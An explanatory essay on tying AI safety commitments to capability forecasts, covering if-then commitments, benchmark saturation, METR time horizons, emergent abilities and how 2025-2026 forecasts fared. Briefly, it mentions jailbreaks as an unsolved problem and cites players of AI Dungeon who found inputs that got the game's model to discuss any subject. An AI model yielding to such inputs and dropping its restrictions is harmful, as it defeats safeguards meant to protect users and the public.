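# Designing AI safety plans for predictable trends and unpredictable breakthroughs

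## Safety commitments and the forecasts behind them

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety commitment is a public promise by a company or government that specified protective measures, or safeguards, will be in place by a specified time or under specified conditions. These companies are mainly frontier developers, which train models that are among the most capable in the world. Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and that a thief could copy and run. A government can make commitments about its own conduct, or it can pass a law that turns a company's promise into a legal duty.

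In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky uses the term "if-then commitment" for a promise that stated safeguards will be in place if a stated condition is met. His detailed example concerns a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get hold of the weights. A developer that cannot meet these requirements should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

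### Why a commitment needs a forecast

Every safeguard has a lead time between the decision to adopt it and the point when it works. Part of that time goes to organizational work such as hiring. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic, a frontier developer, on having to "greatly ramp up hiring" in its security and testing teams to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next safety standard before the models that required it arrived. Another part goes to research, which can't be reliably scheduled. In 2024 Karnofsky still counted resistance to jailbreaks (patterns of dialogue that get a model to ignore its restrictions) as an open problem that might not be solved within any given period.

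Models change every few weeks or months. The research group Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, that set successive records on its index of general capability between September 2024 and June 2026, or one every seven or eight weeks. At that rate, if a safeguard takes a year to build, about seven new models would set records before it is finished.

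If a dangerous ability will arrive at time *T* and the safeguard against it has a lead time of *L*, work on the safeguard must begin by *T* − *L*. Nobody knows *T*, so someone has to estimate it. A company that has not begun is assuming that the ability is further away than the lead time, even if nobody there has written down an estimate.

An if-then commitment names no year. Karnofsky presents that as a strength, since people who expect the danger next year and people who don't expect it at all can sign the same text. But developers still need a forecast to prepare their safeguards, and Karnofsky's primer advises them to draw up a roadmap of the form "we expect these capabilities in *N* years" and to staff their teams accordingly. If the safeguards are late, the fallback is to delay the model. A poor forecast therefore doesn't void an if-then commitment, but it does raise the chance that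 keeping it will mean an expensive pause.

### What forecasters measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. One well-known example, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, reports that GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, compared with roughly 90 percent for human experts. The study also reports that the leading models have since clustered in the high 80s, so the test barely separates them, a condition known as saturation.

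A capability index gets around saturation by combining results from many benchmarks into one number on a common scale. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, relating a model's index value to its expected score, and infers each benchmark's difficulty from models tested on several benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, has a value of 161.7, so its lead over GPT-5 is a little more than half of GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, a model's value can shift slightly when results for other models are added.

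Time horizon measures an AI model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in human working time. The testing organization METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, or 80 percent of the time for a stricter version. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50 percent time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. This is not how long GPT-5 itself works, since models usually finish much faster than people. Its success rate also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

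Even small differences in doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double, matter a great deal when planning a year ahead. A quantity that starts at *x* with a doubling time *d* reaches *x* · 2^(*t*/*d*) after a time *t*. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, according to Sarma and colleagues. At that rate, a horizon of five hours becomes about 16 hours in a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's update of November 2026, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, at which the same five hours become about 50.

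Equal proportional gains in time horizon are also not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for a machine rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

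Finally, training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. It measures an input, whereas the other quantities measure what a model can do. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for frontier models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, doubling about every five to six months. If the largest training run this year takes 10^26 operations and the trend continues, the largest next year will take between 4 and 6 times 10^26. This growth alone doesn't determine how capable the resulting model will be, since better methods can get more out of the same computation.

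### Trend forecasts and milestone forecasts

A trend forecast predicts the value or growth rate of a measured quantity that changes continuously, such as an average benchmark score. A milestone forecast predicts whether or when a particular event will happen, such as an AI proving a named conjecture. Real examples can be hard to sort into these two types.

The forecast "the index will reach 160 by June", made in December 2025, has an event and a deadline, like a milestone forecast, but it can be derived from a trend. The leading model at the time, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 155.1, and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, the remaining 4.9 points would take 0.35 years, until about April 18, 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro passed 160 on April 23.

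The match makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because the slope of 14 points a year uses models from 2026. A line from the first reasoning model to GPT-5.2 Pro gives 14.8 points a year and a date of April 12, which is only slightly less accurate. The choice of trend matters more. Someone who used the 6 points a year of the older, non-reasoning models would have predicted early October and judged the June forecast wrong.

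"160 by June" is a trend forecast phrased as a date, because nothing in particular happens at 160. Changing the target to 161 moves the predicted date by 26 days. The error in the date equals the error in the level divided by the slope, so on a steep trend even a sizeable error in the level shifts the date by only weeks. The date of the actual crossing is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9, and the interval for GPT-5.4 Pro, released seven weeks earlier, also includes 160.

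"Gold at the mathematical olympiad" is harder to classify, but it is a milestone forecast. The International Mathematical Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each, so total scores could be plotted over time. But the contest takes place once a year, a single solved problem can add seven points, and the organizers set the boundary for gold only after marking. The boundary was 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025, so a total of 30 would have earned gold in 2024 but silver in 2025. A forecaster therefore has to predict both performance on six unseen problems and the boundary. Once the organizers publish the boundary and qualified markers grade the answers, there is little room for dispute about whether the forecast was right.

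The argument over "AGI by 2030" starts with the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sarma and colleagues collect several, including a system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level, one that sets and pursues complex goals on its own, and one that automates AI research. The choice of definition can affect a forecast more than anything else in it. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, while for "full automation of labor" it was 2116. People also mean different events. Some mean the first time such a system exists in a laboratory, and others mean its measurable effect on the economy, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major effect on jobs until 2045" can both be true.

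One definition in their collection would even let forecasters treat AGI as a trend. It scores systems on ten cognitive domains and puts GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent of the way to a well-educated adult. Forecasters could then extrapolate a date for 100 percent, as with the index, but only for people who accept that the ten domains are what they meant by AGI. "AGI by 2030" remains a milestone forecast, and it is a bad basis for a commitment because people would dispute whether AGI had arrived and the duty had begun.

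### How to score a forecast

The natural score for a forecast of a quantity is its error, the distance between the predicted and measured values. When growth is exponential, a ratio is more informative than a difference. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 forecast that the longest 50 percent time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. If the final figure were 48 hours, the forecast would be off by 24 hours, or one doubling. With a seven-month doubling time, that would put progress seven months ahead of the forecast. Cotra also gave a range, from 15 hours at the 20th percentile to 40 hours at the 80th. Over many forecasts, about 60 percent of outcomes should fall inside a well-calibrated forecaster's ranges of this kind, so a single hit or miss is weak evidence of calibration.

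Scoring rules for event forecasts use the probability *p* that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The Brier score is (1 − *p*)², and lower is better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not. The logarithmic score, −ln *p*, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily and is infinite if the forecaster gave the actual outcome zero probability.

Forecasts of a quantity can also be scored in this second way if the forecaster divides its range into bands and gives each a probability. In the Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, traders at one point gave 21 percent to a value between 165 and 170, 29 percent to one between 170 and 175, and 7 percent to 185 or more. The logarithmic scores for those outcomes would be 1.56, 1.24 and 2.66. This helps in comparing forecasts of trends with forecasts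 of milestones, because an error of ten hours can't be compared directly with a Brier score of 0.3. An evaluator can express both kinds of forecast as probabilities, or both errors as months early or late, and then measure how much better the forecaster did in each case than a simple rule such as "the recent rate will continue".

Scoring a forecast also requires an agreed outcome, which can be hard to establish even for measured quantities. In March 2026 the best model in Cotra's account had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66. METR warned in May that its task suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The measure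 may also change before a forecast is settled. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated 14 models, and the figures shifted, though generally within the earlier margins of error. Under the Manifold market's rules, if Epoch AI rescales its index, whoever settles the market may adjust the scores or declare the question ambiguous. A safety commitment that refers to an index needs a similar clause.

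AGI forecasts can't be scored yet because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, none has been resolved under agreed criteria. They add that a good record on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones.

### Three ways to tie a commitment

A date-based commitment falls due on a calendar date or at fixed intervals, whatever models can do by then. For example, sixteen companies committed to having safety frameworks ready by the 2025 AI summit in France. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability, found by testing a model, at which safeguards become due, as in Karnofsky's weapons example. An indicator trigger is some other condition that puts a duty into effect, such as the amount of training compute, an incident, or the speed of progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's policy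 of July 2026 uses the speed of progress, with a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research.

If forecasters do better with trends than with breakthroughs, what should a developer or a government tie its safety commitments to? A date, a capability threshold and an indicator each depend on a different forecast. Setting a date requires guessing what models will be able to do on that day. A capability threshold can leave the day open, but whoever sets it still has to guess how much warning there will be before a model crosses it. Using an indicator requires guessing how the thing measured relates to the danger. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute as a highly robust signal and predictions of specific years as a weak one. This seems to favor tying commitments to trends, but the ratings concern how consistent and independent the signals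 are, not how accurate forecasts based on them have been. An average may also hide the particular ability that causes the harm a safeguard is meant to prevent.

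## Why a trend can be predictable when a breakthrough is not

The case for trusting forecasts of trends more than forecasts of breakthroughs has three premises. Averaging performance over many tasks cancels much of the unpredictability of each task. Nobody knows in advance what level of ability a milestone requires, so its date is uncertain even when the trend is predictable. And some abilities appear abruptly while average performance rises smoothly.

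*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) made much of this argument before ChatGPT existed. It starts from scaling laws, which relate the resources used to train a model to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. When developers increased model size, data and compute together, loss fell along a power law (a straight line when both axes are logarithmic) over several orders of magnitude. As loss fell, average performance across many tasks tended to improve, but developers couldn't tell from the loss which particular tasks a new model would be able to do. The paper compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days.

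### Averages and single tasks

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI fitted curves relating training compute to benchmark scores, then used them to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. The average error was about 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, but about 18 points for individual tasks from the larger BIG-Bench collection. The single-task predictions were still better than chance.

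An average over many tasks is easier to predict than the result on a single task because, if a forecaster's errors are independent, overestimates on some tasks offset underestimates on others. If the errors on single tasks have a standard deviation of σ, the error in the average of *n* tasks has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. With σ at 18 points and 100 tasks, that is 1.8 points.

Real errors are correlated, because a better training method can raise scores on most tasks at once. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average is σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is 5.9 points for 100 tasks, and adding more tasks can't bring it below 5.7. Averaging therefore doesn't protect against a change that affects everything, and a forecaster who had averaged a thousand benchmarks would still have missed the faster growth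 that came with reasoning models.

Averaging also discards information that a safety plan may need. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its research agents, which completed 46 percent of tasks lasting two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running trained models. Someone worried about one of these abilities would learn little from the 46 percent figure.

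### From an unknown level to an unknown date

A time horizon that stands at *x*₀ today and has a doubling time *D* reaches a level *L* after a time *T*, where *x*₀ · 2^(*T*/*D*) = *L*. Dividing by *x*₀ and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

*T* = *D* · log₂(*L*/*x*₀).

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. If the milestone needs a level somewhere between *L*low and *L*high, subtracting the earlier date from the later one gives a range of

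*D* · log₂(*L*high/*L*low).

This range remains even if the forecaster knows the trend exactly. It doesn't depend on today's level, so measuring current models better doesn't narrow it.

One expert might think an AI needs a time horizon of 167 hours, a working month, to complete a substantial research project unaided, while another might say 2,000 hours, a working year. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, the lower level is 3.4 doublings away and the higher one 7.0, so the milestone would arrive in 12 to 25 months. With a doubling time of seven months, it would arrive in 24 to 49 months.

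The limit of METR's task suite was 16 hours in May. According to Faisal, the best models could finish tasks about a working week long by November, so the table also gives results for a starting point of 40 hours.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Months to 167 hours | Months to 2,000 hours | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 3.6 months | 12.2 | 25.1 | 12.9 |
| 16 hours | 7 months | 23.7 | 48.8 | 25.1 |
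| 40 hours | 3.6 months | 7.4 | 20.3 | 12.9 |
| 40 hours | 7 months | 14.4 | 39.5 | 25.1 |

A higher starting point brings both dates forward by the same amount, so the range between them stays the same. A shorter doubling time narrows the range but also leaves less time to prepare.

A trend is easier to forecast because the forecaster doesn't have to work out what the milestone requires. A horizon of 16 hours that doubles every 3.6 months reaches 161 hours after a year. If the doubling time is wrong by 10 percent in either direction, the result is between about 131 and 208 hours.

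Errors of that size are realistic. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the example, that factor moves the dates by 4.3 months, while a 10 percent error in the doubling time moves the working-month date by 1.2 months and the working-year date by 2.5 months. The disagreement about what the milestone requires matters more than either error.

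The evidence for this trend has weak points. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. However, Fithian found that difficulty for AI rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, except for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. That makes it more plausible that successive doublings are comparable steps in difficulty, at least for the task lengths researchers have tested.

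A forecaster can turn the range of dates into probabilities. If every doubling between 167 and 2,000 hours is equally likely to contain the required level, the fast trend from 16 hours gives a 45 percent chance that the milestone arrives within 18 months. If it hasn't arrived by then, the forecaster can rule out every level below 512 hours, which leaves a range of seven months. But a developer whose safeguard takes a year to build can't wait for that information, so its safety margin has to cover the original range.

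### Abilities that appear suddenly

GPT-3's arithmetic became a standard example of an ability that appears abruptly as models grow. Ganguli and colleagues report that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) got three-digit additions right less than 1 percent of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters scored 8 percent, and the full 175-billion-parameter model scored 80 percent. On MMLU, a test where guessing gives 25 percent, DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30 percent at sizes below 6 billion parameters and 60 percent at 280 billion. Ganguli and colleagues reason that a single task is a tiny part of what a model learns to predict, so performance on it can change quickly without disturbing the overall loss.

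*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. According to the paper, such an ability cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models.

Some of the suddenness comes from gaps in the data. The full GPT-3 is more than 13 times as large as the 13-billion-parameter version, and scores might have climbed gradually at sizes in between. The scoring may account for more of it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts a 2023 argument by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that all-or-nothing and other nonlinear measures produce apparent jumps, while continuous measures of the same models show smooth improvement.

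If a model doing addition gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*³. Whole-answer scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent then correspond to single-digit scores of 22, 43 and 93 percent. When the whole-answer score rises tenfold, from 8 to 80 percent, the single-digit score only roughly doubles.

A pass mark has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes benchmarks that record only whether a hidden, continuous score exceeds a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and the hidden score varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 5. As the mean rises from 50 to 60 and then to 70, the pass rate rises from 2% to 50% and then to 98%.

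Better scoring doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks models' performance during training on two benchmarks, MMLU and the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, using accuracy and two continuous measures, the probability given to the correct choice and the Brier score. All three begin to improve when the loss falls below a certain value. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) shows that a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, needs a minimum number of layers to solve an artificial retrieval task at a given difficulty, regardless of how it is scored.

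*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, jumped at the same time. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases where training runs with different random starting points split into two groups, one with the ability and one without. The average over many runs changes gradually, but it does little to help a company that trains its largest model once predict whether that model will have the ability.

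*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples, and in models' internal representations during single training runs. They still can't generally tell which jumps in behavior reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

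This dispute matters less for a safety plan than one might expect. If a jump comes from the scoring, a smoother measure can give warning, but only if developers chose it beforehand and know what value corresponds to success. The all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters. For example, a laboratory procedure with 20 steps that must all work succeeds 12 percent of the time if each step is 90 percent reliable, and 82 percent of the time if each is 99 percent reliable. If the jump is real and happens at a fixed loss, developers could predict its date from the trend in loss once they knew that value. In both cases, the value they don't know is *L*, and an abrupt jump makes it harder to estimate because there are few partial successes to learn from.

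Some abilities seem sudden only because nobody had looked for them. Ganguli and colleagues cite AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found inputs that got the game to discuss any subject. The recorded date of a milestone can therefore depend on when somebody tries the right input, which no curve of model performance predicts.

### When the measured trend and the danger diverge

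An accurate forecast of an index is useful only while the index tracks the ability that matters, and the overall score already hides sizeable differences between abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall on Epoch AI's index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scores 170 on the mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering, where Fable scores 167. If the scores for each subject rise by 14 points a year, as the overall score does, Astra's software engineering score is about five months of progress behind its mathematics score.

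The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work may be larger. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met its standard for employees. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the evaluations useful. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, works best when a computer can check the result. Benchmarks also tend to contain such tasks, so they may measure the work on which models improve fastest.

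Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the discrepancy by converting models' index scores into time horizons at 80 percent success and comparing them with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

If the discrepancy were a constant factor of 33, which is about five doublings or 18 months at the recent pace, a planner could add 18 months to every date. Naam's more serious finding is that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the benchmark trend imply. If the gap is growing, the benchmark's doubling time is the wrong number to use in the formula for real work.

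The comparison is weakened by Naam having inferred the benchmark horizons from index scores. Critics have also objected that some internal tasks may be impossible, which would make the companies' figures look worse. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons themselves differ widely, and METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon grows by one order of magnitude in 12 months. A dangerous ability could therefore be a year ahead of the benchmark or a year behind it, so the danger may be near even if models struggle with office work.

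### When AI research changes the slope

The crossing-time formula assumes a constant doubling time, but AI systems now do part of the research that determines the doubling time. The effect may already be large. Cotra reads METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as showing that the company's pace of progress has roughly doubled, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

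In Cotra's account, capability depends on both training compute and how efficiently methods use it. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace of progress. Efficiency research needs both labor and compute for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, labor must speed up by the square of the efficiency speedup, or between four and nine times.

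Better models could speed up the research that produces their successors, which could then speed it up further. But faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that researchers may now need a speedup of about ten times. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported faster coding and more experiments, but warned that other bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress from rising as quickly.

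Forecasters disagreed about this feedback even before these reports. Around the release of GPT-5, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with strong records on general questions, how likely a threefold acceleration was before 2029. The median probability was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters. When asked to assume that AI would outperform people at month-long, open-ended research projects, the two groups gave medians of 20.5 and 18 percent. The sample was small, so the evidence is rough, but it suggests that much of the disagreement was about whether AI would become able to do such projects.

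A small change in the curve has large effects if it continues. Suppose the doubling time is 3.6 months today and changes by a factor of *r* with each doubling. With *N* = log₂(*L*/*x*₀), the crossing time becomes

*T* = *D* · (1 − *r*^*N*)/ln(1/*r*).

If the doubling time shrinks by 10 percent each time (*r* is 0.9), models starting from 16 hours reach the working-month level in 10 months and the working-year level in 18. If the doubling time lengthens by 10 percent each time, they take 14 and 36 months. The working-month date therefore differs by four months between the two cases, and the working-year date by 18 months.

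The trend forecast is also uncertain, because the rate of progress may change. After one year, the predicted horizon is about 119 hours if progress is slowing and 275 if it is accelerating, compared with 161 on the constant trend. After two years, the range is about 570 to 46,000 hours. Past data do little to show which case applies. METR found that a steady exponential fitted much better than an accelerating curve, but only for models released up to March 2025. A planner can use the trend to look about a year ahead, but has to re-estimate the doubling time as new models appear.

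## How well AI trends have been forecast

The forecasts that 421 people made for 2025 directly test extrapolation over one year. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the outcomes. AI Digest, an online publication about AI progress, recruited most of the forecasters through its newsletter and posts on X. About three quarters of the group had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group took fast progress seriously.

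### Five benchmarks a year ahead

Respondents predicted the best score any model would reach on each of five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Four give the percentage of tasks solved. The fifth, METR's RE-Bench, averages results on seven machine learning problems, where 0 is the result of the starting code and 1 is the result of human experts. OpenAI's o3 model raised three of the starting scores around the time of the survey, and the table uses the higher figures.

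| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Real software problems from GitHub | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

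On the four percentage benchmarks, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average, compared with 30 for a forecast of no progress. A no-progress forecast is easy to beat, and on SWE-Bench Verified the forecasters only just beat it. If scores rose steadily through the year, they reached the forecast level after about seven months on Cybench and nine on OSWorld, or about five and three months earlier than predicted.

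The closest matches were partly luck. The RE-Bench outcome comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. Epoch AI first reported an OSWorld outcome of 66.3 percent and later corrected it to 72.6 percent, which doubled the forecasters' error.

A few dozen respondents explained their reasoning. They underestimated scores on Cybench, a hacking test. Many hadn't extrapolated past scores, and many expected companies not to publish high ones. On SWE-Bench Verified, they expected scores to climb quickly to a practical ceiling of about 90 percent, but the best model scored well below that. In Epoch AI's own tests, all models combined had solved only 87 percent of the problems.

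Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. One year of benchmark results was not enough to show which group's long-term forecast was better.

### The same forecasters on risk, revenue and public concern

OpenAI's 2023 safety framework rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. The median survey respondent gave a 65 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for model autonomy during 2025, 60 percent for cybersecurity, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. Three questions are too few to establish much. A fourth, on persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI dropped the category in April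 2025.

The weapons forecast is the most relevant to safety planning. A high rating required a model either to help an expert develop a new kind of threat or to give people with basic training enough help to create a known one. Many respondents doubted that models would help non-experts that much, but Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 did. This ability is close to the one in Karnofsky's example of an if-then commitment. The forecasters did not anticipate it, although they were nearly right about hard mathematics and machine learning.

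They also expected much more public alarm than there was. The median forecast was that 2 percent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but the share rose only from about 0.4 percent to about 0.6 percent.

The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue (the current rate scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as high. The forecast was too low partly because AI Digest supplied a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December 2024 the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion.

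The forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold from the outdated figure, but it grew about 4.8-fold from the correct one. The outdated start lowered the forecast by a factor of 1.36 and the underestimated growth lowered it by a factor of 1.4, so the two errors contributed about equally to the miss. Many respondents used growth rates of up to threefold a year, but even that top rate, applied to the correct start, would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

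### A doubling time that fell by half

METR's time horizon has a longer record, and its growth rate has changed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) split the record by year and found faster growth in each recent period.

| Period or version of the chart | Source | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | METR | 7 months | 3.3 times |
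| 2024 | Greenblatt | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | Greenblatt | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| January 2026 revision | Faisal | about 4 months | 8 times |
| November 2026 update | Faisal | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Some of the change could come from the choice of tasks, since METR warns that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which ones it includes. METR also didn't re-estimate any models from before 2023 for the January revision, so the old and new growth rates for the whole period aren't comparable. But Greenblatt's figures from August 2025, before METR changed the tasks, already show the faster pace.

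Another possible explanation is the easy stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, where models would gain almost four doublings with little real improvement. This could inflate the growth rate for the years when models crossed that stretch, but not for 2026, because GPT-5 had already passed two hours in August 2025.

People who expected an acceleration did not always get the timing right. Before GPT-5, Greenblatt saw fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50 percent time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. The leading model passed eight hours in February 2026, about six months later than in that scenario.

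### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421 forecasters in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. At the long-run pace, that would have grown to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra added a few hours because the recent pace might be faster. The forecast implied a doubling time of just under six months.

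In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The point estimates for the two models imply a doubling time of two months, but the new estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with anything from almost no progress to a thirteenfold gain.

Cotra therefore also looked at individual tasks. METR's collection had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra revisited the forecast in March in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a new guess of more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Reaching that from 12 hours in February requires a doubling time of 3.5 months or less.

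According to Faisal, by November the best models could finish tasks that take people about a working week. If that means a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, the recent pace would bring it to about 50 hours by the end of December. The January forecast would then be too low by a factor of two, and the March guess too high by at least a factor of two. The November figure is rough, however, because Faisal gives no success rate for it and most of the human times in METR's new collection are estimates.

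Participants in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, made a similar mistake over a shorter period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round, open from April 20 to May 11, in which they forecast the longest time horizon at 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the round closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model.

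The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so the forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of 7.1 months, almost exactly METR's original figure. A doubling time of four months would have given a forecast of about 6.4 hours. As with revenue, the starting figure was out of date, because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two weeks before the survey opened but METR hadn't yet published a measurement of it.

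On a longer-range question, the panel expected progress to slow. The median expert gave an even chance that a model would reach eight hours at 80 percent success by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Even the old pace of one doubling every seven months would have reached eight hours in September 2027. The experts' two medians together imply only about one and a quarter doublings in the three to four years after 2026.

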